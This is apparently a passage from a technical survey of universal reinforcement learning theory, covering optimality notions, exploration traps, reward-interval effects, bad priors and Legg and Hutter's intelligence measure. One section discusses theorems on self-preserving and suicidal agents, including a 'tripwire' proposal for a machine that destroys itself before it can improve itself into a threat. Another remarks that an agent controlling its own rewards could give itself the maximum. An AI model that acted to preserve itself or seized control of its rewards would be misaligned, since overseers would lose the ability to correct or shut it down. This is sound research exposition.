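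Thompson sampling isn't strongly optimal. In one example from *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, the agent gives up a steady reward to look for another that might have appeared two steps away. An agent that knew the other reward wasn't there would turn back after the first step, but Thompson sampling completes the plan it has sampled. With γ = 0.95, it loses at least 0.024 in value each time, and this happens infinitely often.

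Neither optimality in mean nor weak optimality implies the other. An agent that makes a serious mistake only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on is weakly optimal, but its expected gap does not tend to zero. Another agent divides time into stretches, each as long as all the time before it, and wastes the whole kth stretch with probability 1/k, independently of the others. The chance of being in a wasted stretch tends to zero, so this agent is optimal in mean. But the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, so the agent wastes infinitely many stretches. If the gap is 1 throughout each wasted stretch, the average gap is at least 1/2 at the end of each one, so the agent is not weakly optimal.

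Thompson sampling under the quadratic discount could behave similarly, because once ε_t is below 1/2 the agent follows each plan for more steps than it has already taken. Cohen and colleagues describe Thompson sampling as weakly optimal in all computable environments, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves only optimality in mean and leaves weak optimality open.

Randomness is essential here. A deterministic policy in a deterministic environment produces only one history, so its expected gap equals its actual gap. Optimality in mean is then the same as strong optimality, which Lattimore and Hutter ruled out.

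### Inq and exploration without commitment

The Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner (Inq) is strongly optimal with probability 1 in every computable environment if its horizon is bounded. Cohen and colleagues call a horizon bounded if, for every fraction ε > 0, some fixed number of steps covers all but ε of the remaining discount weight, whatever the agent's age. Geometric discounting satisfies this condition.

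Like BayesExp, Inq looks for informative plans, which Cohen and colleagues call expeditions, but it never commits to finishing one. At every step, the probability of taking the next action of a given m-step expedition is at most 1/(m²(m+1)), and also at most a constant times the information the expedition was expected to yield. For a ten-step expedition, the first limit is 1/1,100, and the agent has to make this unlikely choice ten times in a row to complete it. At any point in an expedition, Inq will probably stop exploring at the next step, so its value stays close to what it would be without exploration.

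These small probabilities are still large enough for learning. If ρ is the probability of taking each step of an m-step expedition, the agent completes the expedition with probability at least ρ^m. The information available from the expedition is at least proportional to ρ, so the expected gain is at least proportional to ρ^(m+1). Inq gives complex environments slightly less weight than AIXI does, so its initial beliefs have finite entropy and these gains have a finite total. Therefore ρ must tend to zero for every m, and so must the information that any m-step plan could provide. Eventually the agent can predict the results of all plans of any fixed length, including those it does not follow. With a bounded horizon, this is enough to choose nearly optimal actions.

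The argument fails when the horizon is unbounded. The agent's predictions for the next 100 or 1,000 steps become accurate over time, but its predictions at age t for the next t steps may never become accurate. Cohen and colleagues "tenuously suspect" that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal in all computable environments.

The impossibility proofs do not settle this for randomised policies. In the proof for the quadratic discount, going down loses a little reward, and in the second environment it gives a reward of 1 after a full run of t downs that began at step t. Suppose an agent starts going down at each step t = 2^j, from j = 2 onwards, and after every down stops with probability (ln j)/t. It completes the full run with probability about 1/j. These probabilities sum to infinity, so the agent completes infinitely many full runs and finds the hidden reward if there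 is one. At any point in a run, however, it expects to continue for only about t/ln j more steps, which is a shrinking fraction of its horizon, so the gap tends to zero. This agent is strongly optimal in both of the proof's environments, although it would fail in many others.

Cohen and colleagues also compared approximate versions of Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling in simulated grids with a single dispenser that gave a reward 75% of the time. On a 10 × 10 grid, Inq did about as well as the other two. On a 20 × 20 grid, Inq and BayesExp did better than Thompson sampling, which moved at random whenever it sampled a world where the dispenser was too far away to plan for. All the agents used γ = 0.99 but planned only six steps ahead, so the experiment compares methods of exploration and does not test the theorem about horizons.

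The table summarises the results for all computable environments and computable discounts.

| Horizon | Example | Deterministic policies | Randomised policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded | geometric | weak optimality possible (burst policy, BayesExp), strong impossible | strong optimality possible (Inq) |
| Unbounded, but a vanishing fraction of age | e^(−√k)/√k | weak optimality possible (BayesExp), strong impossible | optimality in mean possible (Thompson sampling), strong open in 2019 |
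| At least a fixed fraction of age | quadratic, other power discounts, near-harmonic | weak and strong optimality impossible | optimality in mean possible (Thompson sampling), weak not settled by these proofs, strong open in 2019 |

### Where a longer horizon helps

In smaller classes of environments, a growing horizon can make learning easier. The main result is Hutter's 2002 self-optimising theorem, which in its general form allows a different policy π_t for each step t. If the gap of π_t after the first t − 1 steps tends to zero in every environment ν of the class as t grows, then the gap of the Bayesian policy, which maximises value in the mixture over that class, also tends to zero.

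The proof is short. Write w(ν|h) for the weight of ν after history h, and gap_ν(π) for the amount by which π falls short of the optimum in ν from then on. If μ is the real environment and B is the Bayesian policy, then

w(μ|h) · gap_μ(B) ≤ Σ_ν w(ν|h) · gap_ν(B) ≤ Σ_ν w(ν|h) · gap_ν(π_t)

The first inequality holds because no gap is negative. The second holds because B has the highest average value under these weights, and therefore the smallest average gap. The right-hand side tends to zero by assumption. With probability 1, the weight of the real environment stays above some positive number, so gap_μ(B) tends to zero too.

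The policies π_t must succeed after any history the Bayesian agent produces, even one with little exploration. In ergodic Markov decision processes with finitely many states, where the agent can always return to every state, they can do this by ignoring the past and exploring afresh. If this exploration takes 1,000 steps, then under the quadratic discount those steps hold about half of the remaining weight when they start at step 1,000, but only 0.1% when they start at step 1,000,000. Under a geometric discount with γ = 0.95, they hold practically all of the remaining weight whenever they start.

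The earlier choice between a safe action A and an uncertain action B is a simple *bandit*, a problem with the same set of options at every step. With a weight of 1/100 on the better possibility for B, the agent with γ = 0.95 never tries B. Under the quadratic discount, waiting one more step is better as long as the odds in favour of B, 1 to 99, are below 2/(k+2), so the agent tries B by step 197. It would eventually try B with any positive weight on the better possibility.

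The effect reverses in the universal class because its environments can adapt to the horizon. As in the impossibility proof for the quadratic discount, a longer horizon may then only lengthen the search needed to find a reward.

Permanent traps create a further problem for a farsighted Bayesian agent. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* constructs a "dogmatic" mixture that puts most of its weight on environments where any departure from a chosen computable policy gives reward 0 forever. While the agent follows that policy, it never sees evidence that departing is safe. AIXI with this mixture keeps following the policy as long as the policy's expected value stays above a small preset level. It can get stuck on an inferior bandit option, even with a growing horizon, because its mixture contains traps that the real environment lacks. The self-optimising theorem for ergodic processes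 applies only if the agent's mixture is limited to such processes. An agent that considers only the next reward is not deterred by the prospect of a permanent loss.

A horizon that grows more slowly than age combines some of the advantages of both. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* shows that, in an environment that allows recovery from mistakes, the undiscounted reward per step that an agent optimal in mean loses relative to the best policy tends to zero. The theorem requires positive, decreasing discount weights and a horizon that becomes a vanishing fraction of age. Recovery means that even after the worst possible start, the best attainable value approaches what it would have been after a perfect start. A growing horizon makes this much easier because a fixed delay in recovering matters less and less. The weights e^(−√k)/√k meet the theorem's conditions and make recovery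 possible in every finite-state environment where the agent can travel between all states.

### The cost of exploring everything

In environments with traps, the exploration that makes an agent optimal in the limit can also destroy it. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* proves that for any event, most notably the agent's own destruction, a strongly optimal agent will with probability 1 either cause the event or eventually lose access to it.

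The theorem's "No Heaven" assumption is that the agent's value in the real environment does not approach the maximum of 1. If the agent tries some plan only finitely often, despite continued opportunities, then another computable environment matches everything the agent has seen but gives the maximum reward forever if the agent tries the plan once more. A strongly optimal agent has to succeed in that environment too, so it must try every computable plan infinitely often. If a plan has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the probability of surviving 500 attempts is 0.7%, and the probability of surviving infinitely many is zero.

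The result holds for every discount sequence, so choosing a different horizon does not avoid it. The conclusion is slightly weaker for weakly optimal agents, which may survive if opportunities for their destruction become rare enough. Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq all try everything in this sense, even where the No Heaven assumption fails.

The alternative to destruction is that the agent becomes "incapacitated", which the paper defines as no longer having recurring opportunities to destroy itself with at least some fixed probability. This covers both an agent locked in a cell and one in a world whose dangers gradually disappear. The paper argues that a capable agent in the real world could lose all such opportunities only by losing much of its ability to act. That claim is plausible but is not part of the proof, which also gives no estimate of how soon destruction would occur.

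This makes AIXI's tendency to stop exploring look more reasonable. One of the paper's authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, so he could never rule out that he was missing something valuable.

The proposed remedy is an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, possibly a human. Mentee normally maximises expected reward under its beliefs, but it sometimes lets the mentor choose the action, more often when it expects to learn more about the environment and the mentor's policy. In the limit, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control tends to zero. In a simple simulated environment with traps, it did better than both its mentor and the existing asymptotically optimal agents.

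This guarantee is weaker than asymptotic optimality, since Mentee may never discover a good plan that the mentor would not try. It also depends on the mentor's caution. The paper argues for having the mentor explore for the agent, rather than only veto dangerous actions, because people may fail to recognise a complicated danger that they would never have run into themselves. If a mentor can reliably recognise danger, the paper describes a veto as better because it interferes less with the agent. Mentee's guarantee also requires a bounded horizon, as Inq's does, so it covers geometric discounting but not the quadratic discount.

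## What does the choice of reward interval do to behaviour?

Most of the theorems so far assume rewards between 0 and 1. In an environment that never ends, the choice of interval doesn't affect behaviour, so an agent with rewards between −1 and 0 acts the same way. But AIXI's universal mixture includes environments that can end, and the rewards that would have followed then count as 0. The agent therefore has a reason to avoid an ending if 0 is the worst possible reward, and a reason to seek one if 0 is the best.

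### When the interval makes no difference

Suppose a designer replaces every reward r by c·r + d, with c positive, and keeps the same summable discount sequence. If the environment is a probability measure, every future step is certain to take place, so the agent receives the extra d at each of them. This adds d·Γ_t to its discounted total. After division by Γ_t, the new value of a policy π is

V′(π) = c · V(π) + d

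Shifting and rescaling rewards to fit a different interval changes every policy's value by the same rule, so the best policy stays the best. For example, rewards between −1 and 1 can be made to fit the usual interval from 0 to 1 by replacing r with (r + 1)/2.

In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter mistakenly state this rule for any real c. A negative c reverses the agent's preferences, and c = 0 makes the agent indifferent between all outcomes. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives the correct condition, c > 0.

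### A shift pays the agent for surviving

In a semimeasure, step k may never take place. Let S(π) be the share of the remaining discount weight that the agent can expect to live through:

S(π) = (1/Γ_t) · Σ_{k≥t} γ_k · P(the interaction reaches step k under π)

The agent receives the extra d only at steps that take place, so

V′(π) = c · V(π) + d · S(π)

Scaling rewards by c still preserves the ranking of policies, because an ending is worth 0 before and after scaling. Adding a constant d can change the ranking unless all policies have the same S. A positive d rewards survival, and a negative d penalises it.

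Suppose the agent can either continue forever for a reward of 0.5 per step or end the interaction immediately. Continuing has value 0.5 and S = 1, while ending has value 0 and S = 0, so the agent continues. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, continuing is worth −0.5 and ending is still worth 0, so the agent ends the interaction. The preference switches at d = −0.5. On the scale from −1 to 1 that some intelligence tests use, the reward of 0.5 becomes 0, so the agent is indifferent.

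The effect can occur even when all rewards are positive. In Wyeth and Hutter's perilous environment, always playing safe for a reward of 1 has value 1 and S = 1. Always taking the risky action, which gives a reward of 2 but ends the interaction half the time, has value 2/3 and S = 1/3. Adding d = −0.5 to every reward makes the two values equal. If the designer instead subtracts 0.6, the rewards become 0.4 and 1.4, and the risky policy has the higher value, about 0.47 compared with 0.4 for the safe one.

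### Self-preserving and suicidal agents

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter interpret the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying. A policy can choose an action only after a history that ends in a percept. If the environment returns no percept, the agent sees and does nothing more, which they consider a natural meaning of death.

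They compare this with a more familiar model, in which a dead agent enters a state it can never leave and receives the same percept forever. For any semimeasure, they construct a second environment by adding a "death percept" with reward 0. This percept receives the missing probability and, once it appears, repeats at every later step. The second environment is an ordinary probability measure, and every policy has the same value in both environments because the added terms are all zero. An agent that uses semimeasures therefore behaves as if death gave reward 0 at every step, even though nobody specified that reward in its design.

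The paper proves two theorems about an agent that knows its environment. If rewards are bounded and non-negative, the agent never takes an action that leads to certain immediate death. If rewards are bounded and negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. The paper assumes that after every history at least one action has a non-zero value, since otherwise the agent would have no reason to prefer any action over another.

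The second theorem needs strictly negative rewards. On the interval from −1 to 0, which the paper uses to describe the result, an action that gives a reward of 0 forever has the same value as death. Neither theorem covers uncertain or delayed death. The agent with rewards of 0.4 and 1.4 satisfies the first theorem's condition on rewards, yet it accepts a one-half chance of dying at every step. Such cases require comparing V and S.

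Delay has a different effect under the iterative definition of value, which counts a reward only if the interaction continues forever. Suppose the agent loses 0.5 per step for 100 steps and then dies. With γ = 0.95, the recursive value of this plan is about −0.497, so dying at once is much better. The iterative value is 0 whether the agent dies at once or after 100 steps, because losses before death aren't counted.

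### What a surviving agent believes

AIXI does not know its environment, so it has to estimate its chance of dying. If the real environment never ends, this estimate tends to zero as the agent's history grows. Martin, Everitt and Hutter prove that the agent becomes overconfident in a dangerous environment.

Each dangerous environment has a safe counterpart, which divides the probability of each percept by the total probability of all percepts so that the results sum to 1. Suppose the real environment carries a 1% chance of death at every step and the agent starts with equal weights on it and its counterpart. Each step the agent survives multiplies the odds in favour of the dangerous environment by 0.99. The odds are about 0.37 to 1 after 100 steps and about 0.007 to 1 after 500. Only the agent's death could be evidence for the dangerous environment, and the agent cannot learn from that.

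In the perilous environment with the original rewards of 1 and 2, an agent that knows the danger avoids the risk. An agent that gives equal weight to this environment and its safe counterpart takes the risk, because it expects at least 1/2 · 2/3 + 1/2 · 2 = 4/3 from doing so. If it survives, the odds that the action is dangerous fall by half, and it takes the risk again.

The paper also proves that AIXI's estimated chance of death tends to zero in every computable dangerous environment, whatever the agent does. With a constant 1% risk of death, no agent lives forever, so the limit there can only describe agents that have survived by luck for longer and longer. The result is more informative about environments whose dangers fade, where some agents survive indefinitely.

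An agent that avoids danger learns less about it. Suppose one action is always safe and another is jumping off a cliff. AIXI with non-negative rewards never jumps, so its history fits both an environment where the jump is lethal and one where it is harmless, and their relative weights never change. It becomes sure that it will go on living, but not that it would survive the jump.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter suggest that suicidal agents might serve as a "tripwire": a machine with negative rewards would destroy itself once it became competent enough to do so, before it could improve itself into a threat. They call the proposal tentative and point out that a suicidal machine is itself dangerous. Their theorem on suicide gives the proposal limited support because it covers an agent that knows a certain and immediate death is available. A learning agent that tried to end itself and failed would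 lower its estimated probability that the method works.

### The same effect in practical reinforcement learning

This problem also arises in ordinary learning systems when a task can end early and the software assigns no reward afterwards. In imitation learning, where an agent learns from demonstrations, some methods train a classifier to output a number D between 0 and 1 that measures how closely the agent's behaviour resembles the demonstrator's. They then convert D into a reward. The formula −log(1 − D) always gives a positive reward, while log D always gives a negative one. At D = 0.5, the first gives about 0.69 per step and the second about −0.69.

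According to *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018), the positive form has worked well in environments that call for staying alive, whereas the negative form cannot learn a survival bonus. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) describes a failure of each form. Agents with positive rewards put off finishing a task, and agents with negative rewards end the episode as soon as they can. Both papers trace the bias to the implicit reward of 0 after an episode ends. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* has the agent learn a reward for the final state instead. According to the 2020 paper, this does not work when an episode can end in several ways and only some of them complete the task.

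A similar ambiguity arises when a program infers rewards from people's choices between short stretches of behaviour. Adding a constant to every reward may leave the predicted choices unchanged but alter whether ending the task is desirable. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes fixing the constant by adding a permanent state after the task ends, where the reward is always 0. This assumes that the time after the end is worth 0. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) notes that people may not share this assumption, for instance if finishing one task frees the agent for another rewarding one.

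### Priors that make the agent indifferent

The lowest reward also matters in environments that never end, because the prior can make the agent expect that reward as a punishment for some actions. The prior is the set of initial weights on environments, and it depends on the choice of universal computer. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) constructs two priors that make AIXI behave badly, even though both give every candidate environment a positive weight.

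The *indifference prior* applies to an agent with a fixed lifetime m. Suppose it has two actions, 0 and 1. Every program on the new universal computer begins with m extra bits, and the computer swaps the agent's action for the other one at each step where the extra bit is 1. All 2^m strings of extra bits are equally likely. For m = 1, any environment in which action 0 leads to a reward therefore has an equally weighted counterpart in which action 1 does. For longer lifetimes, every sequence of actions is equally likely to reach the environment, regardless of what the agent chooses. The agent expects the same percepts whatever it does, so every policy is optimal, and the agent's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties.

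This result depends on there being a last step, but not on the reward interval. The chance of an early ending is also the same for every policy, so adding a constant to the rewards leaves the policies tied. They are no longer tied if the lifetime is made longer and the universal computer stays the same, because the computer does not scramble actions after step m. With discounting and no last step, the agent is only nearly indifferent at the start. If γ = 0.95 and m = 90, the first 90 rewards have the same expected total under every policy and the rest carry less than 1% of the weight, so any two policies differ in value by less than 0.01.

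Leike and Hutter consider this prior unnatural because its universal computer has no programs of m bits or fewer. An agent with a lifetime of a million steps would need a computer on which even the simplest environment takes more than a million bits to describe.

### Priors that enforce a policy

The *dogmatic prior*, which the previous section described in outline, is harder to dismiss. Choose any computable policy π and a small number ε. Let ν be an environment that behaves exactly like the mixture ξ as long as the agent follows π, and pays 0 forever from the first departure onwards. The new mixture is

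ξ′ = ½ · ν + (ε/2) · ξ

While the agent follows π, ν and ξ predict the same percepts, so their weights stay at 1/(1+ε) for ν and ε/(1+ε) for ξ. Departing from π earns nothing in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so its value is at most ε/(1+ε), which is less than ε. The value of following π is at least its value under ξ alone. As long as π's value under ξ exceeds ε, the next action of π is the only optimal one.

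With ε = 0.01, the threat has 99% of the weight, and the agent stops following π only when it expects less than 0.01 from continuing. In Leike and Hutter's example, the policy predicts every third bit of a sequence correctly and earns 1/3 per step on average. AIXI with this prior follows the policy and does worse than random guessing, which would earn 1/2.

The threshold ε is measured from the lowest reward. If the environment never gives a reward below 0.5 but the threatened punishment still gives 0, the agent eventually expects at least about 0.5 from π and has no reason to leave it. If the environment's rewards and the punishment's reward both rise by 0.5, the threshold rises too, and the agent leaves π when the reward it expects from π falls close to 0.5.

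The threat can also be an ending instead of an endless reward of 0. With rewards between 0 and 1, this makes no difference, because both are worth 0. Subtracting 1 from every reward turns the endless 0 into an endless −1, but the ending is still worth 0, which is now the highest possible value. Suppose π reliably earned 0.5 per step before the subtraction and so earns −0.5 after it. With ε = 0.01, departing from π is worth at least −0.0099, so the agent departs at once.

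The horizon determines which of a policy's rewards count towards its value. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI succeeds at sequence prediction if it always considers only the next reward, and joke that such an agent is too hedonistic for hell to deter it. But the punishment begins on the step where the agent departs from the policy, so even a short-sighted agent takes it into account and stays with a policy that yields 0.5 at every step. The agent seems to escape because the policy that predicts every third bit yields 0 on the other two. Once it has learned this, it gives up almost no reward by departing on those steps. It then receives a reward where ν predicted none, which permanently rules out ν. An agent with γ = 0.95 still counts the rewards for later correct predictions, so it never departs to test ν.

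Under discounting, for any chosen margin, some universal mixture keeps AIXI's value at the start within that margin of π's value in every environment. For a margin of 0.01 and γ = 0.95, AIXI has to copy only the first 90 actions of π. With a fixed lifetime, every policy is the unique optimal policy for some mixture, at least along the histories it can produce. An AIXI with a badly chosen prior can therefore have a universal intelligence score arbitrarily close to the minimum, as measured by the original mixture ξ. Conversely, some mixture gives a policy of doing nothing a score close to the maximum.

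One proposed defence is to admit a universal computer only if it and a chosen reference computer can simulate each other with short programs. This excludes the indifference prior for long lifetimes, because that prior needs m extra bits. It does not exclude the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.01 if π is simple, because that prior needs only 7 extra bits in one direction and a short description of π and ε in the other. The defence also does not specify which reference computer to use.

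### Ignorance instead of death

Wyeth and Hutter question whether the missing probability stands for death. A program that stops producing percepts may describe a world that ends, or it may just be a predictor that makes no further predictions. They know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of dying.

On their alternative reading, the missing probability could belong to any continuation. If a semimeasure gives 1/4 each to the symbols 0 and 1, the true probability of a 1 may lie anywhere from 1/4 to 3/4. All the probability measures that fit the semimeasure in this way form a *credal set*. A cautious agent picks the policy whose lowest expected utility across this set is highest. It can calculate that lowest value with the *Choquet integral*, a way of averaging that still works when probabilities do not add up to 1.

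If rewards are non-negative and 0 is among them, the worst continuation has reward 0 forever, and the calculation produces the standard recursive value. The two readings give different values when the lowest possible reward is not 0. In the perilous environment, the only rewards are 1 and 2, so the worst continuation still gives 1 per step. Always taking the risk is then worth 2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3, more than playing safe. Another option, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff, is to *normalise* the remaining probabilities by scaling them up until they add up to 1.

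| Treatment of missing probability | Value of the risky policy (safe policy: 1) | After subtracting 0.6 from all rewards (safe policy: 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| An ending that pays 0 | 0.67, agent plays safe | 0.47, agent takes the risk |
| Worst case, lowest possible reward 1 (then 0.4) | 1.33, agent takes the risk | 0.73, agent takes the risk |
| Worst case, lowest possible reward 0 (then −0.6) | 0.67, agent plays safe | 0.07, agent plays safe |
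| Normalised | 2, agent takes the risk | 1.4, agent takes the risk |

Only the first treatment is sensitive to the shift. Under the worst-case rule, the lowest reward moves with all the others, so adding a constant raises every policy's value equally. However, the worst-case rule is sensitive to which rewards are listed as possible. The second and third rows differ only in whether that list includes a 0, which this environment never gives.

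The worst-case rule also has a computational advantage. Unlike the standard value, the worst-case value at the start stays lower semicomputable when rewards can be negative, provided a program can calculate the total discount weight. This is because one can shift the rewards so that none is negative, approximate the value from below, and then undo the shift. However, Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance alone does not justify pessimism, and they suggest looking for a normalisation with a better philosophical foundation.

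Their framework also lets a designer replace rewards with a utility for every history, including histories that end. The designer then chooses the value of an ending explicitly, but the continuity requirement limits that choice. Suppose every step gives a reward of 0.5, the discount weights add up to 1, and an ending adds a bonus of 1 whenever it comes. Ending later always gives a higher total, approaching 1.5, but never ending gives only 0.5, so no policy is optimal, as in the delay example. A constant reward for each step after death avoids this problem, because the total discount weight of those steps shrinks to zero as death comes later.

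### Is zero reward a convention?

Let an ended interaction pay a reward δ at every later step instead of 0. The value of a policy becomes

V(π) + δ · (1 − S(π))

Adding the same constant to δ and to all other rewards raises every policy's value by that constant, so it changes no choice. Setting δ to 0 is therefore a convention, but the interval chosen for the other rewards is a substantive assumption because it fixes where δ lies relative to them. With δ at 0, the interval from 0 to 1 makes an ending as bad as the worst life, the interval from −1 to 0 makes it as good as the best, and the interval from −1 to 1 puts it in the middle.

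Leike and Hutter write in *Bad Universal Priors* that "nothing hinges on the interpretation" of missing probability, and call semimeasures mainly a technical trick. That is fair for their theorems, which keep rewards between 0 and 1. But if a designer shifts the interval, the agent's choices can change, regardless of whether the missing probability is interpreted as death, ignorance or a technicality. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) makes the corresponding point about practical systems. It is standard to assign a value of 0 after termination to represent "no information", but this is too low if rewards are always positive and too high if they are always negative.

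For AIXI, the assumption matters most for actions it has not tried. In a safe environment, the missing probability fades along the path the agent takes, so shifting the rewards loses its effect there. Off that path, an agent with rewards between 0 and 1 may keep avoiding a harmless action because some program stops after it. The same program gives an agent with rewards between −1 and 0 a reason to try the action.

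## Can the environment carry the bound instead of the discount?

Someone has to choose a discount sequence, whether it is part of the agent or of the score. Legg and Hutter avoid this choice by limiting the environments instead. Their universal intelligence measure includes only *reward-summable* environments, whose total reward over all time can never exceed 1.

### The two jobs of a discount

Legg and Hutter observe that discounting keeps the total reward finite and sets how much a late reward is worth compared with an early one. They wanted a single definition of intelligence that does not depend on γ. If the total reward from any environment is at most 1, the total is finite without a discount. The preference between early and late reward then comes from the environment, which determines when rewards arrive.

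Legg and Hutter (2006) had already made this proposal in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, and illustrated the problem with a simple environment in which the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. One agent always chooses at random. Another chooses 0 for 100 steps, then 1 up to step 5,000, and then chooses at random. The first agent does better for the first 100 steps, the second does better for the next 4,900, and in the long run they do equally well.

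This environment pays too much to be reward-summable, so its rewards have to shrink, and they can do so in many ways:

| Reward for choosing 1 at step k | Random agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| 2^(−k) | 0.5 | less than 10^(−30) |
| 1/(k(k+1)) | 0.5 | 0.0098 |
| 1/5,000 up to step 5,000, then 0 | 0.5 | 0.98 |

Each row is a separate environment with its own weight 2^(−K), and the score includes all of them. Legg and Veness (2011) therefore remark in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that the measure in effect considers every computable distribution of rewards.

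### The alternating and slide environments

Two of Legg and Hutter's example environments give rewards on the order of 2^(−k) at step k. In the alternating environment, the agent can go up or down and receives 2^(−k) whenever its action differs from the previous one. The first such reward is possible at step 2, so an agent that alternates at every step receives a total of 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2.

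In the playground-slide environment, sliding down at step k gives a reward of 2^(−k). An agent that alternates between climbing and sliding receives a total reward of 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3, compared with 1/16 for one that always rests. Resting once before starting to climb reduces the total from 0.333 to 0.198.

In both environments, the first few steps settle almost everything:

| After step | Share of the best total already paid, alternating | Share already paid, slide |
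|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 87.5% | 93.8% |
| 6 | 96.9% | 98.4% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 99.9% |

The rewards shrink as they would under a geometric discount with γ = 1/2, which has a half-tail horizon of one step. The definition does not require them to shrink this fast. If the alternating environment gave rewards of 1/(k(k+1)) instead, the best total would still be 1/2, but 18% of it would remain after step 10.

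These examples don't quite fit the definitions. The 2006 definition allows only finitely many different rewards, so that an agent cannot receive unlimited information in one step, and the 2007 definition also requires a finite set of percepts. But the rewards 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on take infinitely many values. With finitely many values, there is a smallest positive reward. If it is 0.01, for example, a reward-summable environment can give a positive reward at most 100 times.

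A random environment can avoid this problem. It draws a hidden step number k with probability 2^(−k), then gives a reward of 1 at step k if the agent alternates there. Every other reward is 0. The expected total is the same as before, the actual total never exceeds 1, and the only rewards are 0 and 1. The rewards now give the agent very little feedback, but the observations can provide it.

Other versions of the definition limit only the expected total reward. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) assumes that values stay below some constant c. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (Alexander, Du and colleagues, 2023) also leaves any discounting to the environments. It uses a finite set of rewards and requires every agent's expected total to lie between −1 and 1. Under that rule, the alternating environment could hold a separate lottery at each step k, paying 1 with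 probability 2^(−k) if the agent changes its action. A lucky agent might then collect a total of 2 or 3, which Legg and Hutter's condition forbids.

### Converting one kind of environment into the other

Nobody loses a discounted environment by moving to reward-summable ones. Take any environment with rewards between 0 and 1 and any summable discount sequence, and replace the reward r_k at step k by

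(γ_k/Γ_1) · r_k

These factors add up to 1, so the new total cannot exceed 1, and the expected new total is exactly the old discounted value. With γ = 0.95, the factors are 0.05, 0.0475, 0.0451 and so on. An agent that knows the factors can divide by them to recover the old rewards. Under a fixed lifetime the factors eventually become 0 and division fails, but the environment can then include the old reward in its observation. If a program can compute the factors as exact fractions, describing the new environment takes only a fixed number of extra bits, so its weight falls by at most a constant factor.

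The reverse conversion fails. Suppose an environment gives a single reward of 1 when the agent first chooses to collect it, however late that is. This environment is reward-summable because its total reward is at most 1. In a discounted environment with rewards of at most B, the discounted reward from step t onwards is at most B · Γ_t, which goes to zero as t grows. Here, however, a reward of 1 remains available until the agent collects it. With γ = 0.95, the reward would have to be about 169 at step 100 and 28,500 at step 200 to be worth 1 after discounting. No bounded reward interval is large enough for every step, and changing the discount sequence does not help, because the weights of every summable sequence go to zero.

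Legg and Hutter's condition is therefore strictly more permissive than any single discount combined with bounded rewards. The additional environments it allows will matter for whether a highest score exists.

### Can anything guarantee the limit?

Legg and Hutter expected the objection that bounded totals are unrealistic. A game such as chess can easily respect a limit, but if the environment is the whole universe, nothing would keep the total reward from exceeding 1. They reply that a reward is an interpretation of the state of the world, like the pain of touching something hot, and not something the universe itself gives out. Strictly speaking, the model should have an agent, an environment, and a goal system that assigns rewards based on the environment's state. The agent must not control the rewards, or it could simply give itself the maximum, which they compare to taking drugs. The limit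 is then a property of the goal system, which they include in the environment only for convenience.

This answers the objection about physics, but not the one about time. Whoever builds the goal system must still decide how to spread a total reward of at most 1 over an endless future. Legg and Hutter suggest geometric or harmonic discounting as simple ways to do this, which brings back the choice of discount they had removed from the score. *Modifying Universal Intelligence Measure*, a forum post, objects that the limit on total reward does not reflect reality and might exclude something infinitely important. A commenter replies that without a limit one may end up comparing infinities.

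Legg and Veness, who tried to turn the measure into a working test, object that "we have no way of knowing if a program will respect the bound". For example, an environment could give a reward of 1 at the first step, run program number n in the background, and give another reward of 1 if that program ever halts. Its total reward exceeds the bound exactly when program n halts, and no algorithm can determine this for every n, because that would solve the halting problem.

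This objection to the definition is weaker than it looks, because a short piece of added code can enforce the limit on any program without testing whether the program already respects it. The code keeps a running total and cuts any reward that would take it above 1. Programs that already respected the limit behave as before. But if an ordinary environment offers up to 1 at every step, the agent may reach the limit at the first step, and nothing it does later will count. For their own test, Legg and Veness preferred undiscounted rewards from a bounded interval over trials of fixed length.

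### Rewards that come before the agent can learn

Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, points out that an agent needs time to learn about a new environment, but the score counts from the first step. Lucky early choices in simple environments can therefore outweigh good choices in difficult ones.

We can compare three agents in the alternating environment. The first acts at random forever. The second acts at random for ten steps while it learns the rule, then alternates perfectly. The third happens to alternate in its first three actions, then repeats the same action forever.

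| Agent | Rewards of 2^(−k) | Rewards of 1/(k(k+1)) |
|---|---|---|
| Never learns, acts at random | 0.2500 | 0.250 |
| Learns after ten steps | 0.2505 | 0.295 |
| Lucky at first, then stuck | 0.3750 | 0.250 |

With rewards of 2^(−k), learning adds almost nothing to an agent's total reward, and the agent that got stuck earns more than the one that learned the rule. With the slower schedule, the agent that learned the rule earns more.

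Hibbard also gives a reason to count from the first step. Doing so favours agents that learn quickly, and speed of learning is part of intelligence. He does not settle which weighting over time is best, but he argues that it should differ between environments, because more complex ones take longer to learn. If all environments shared the same time weights, even the best agents would earn next to nothing in very complex ones.

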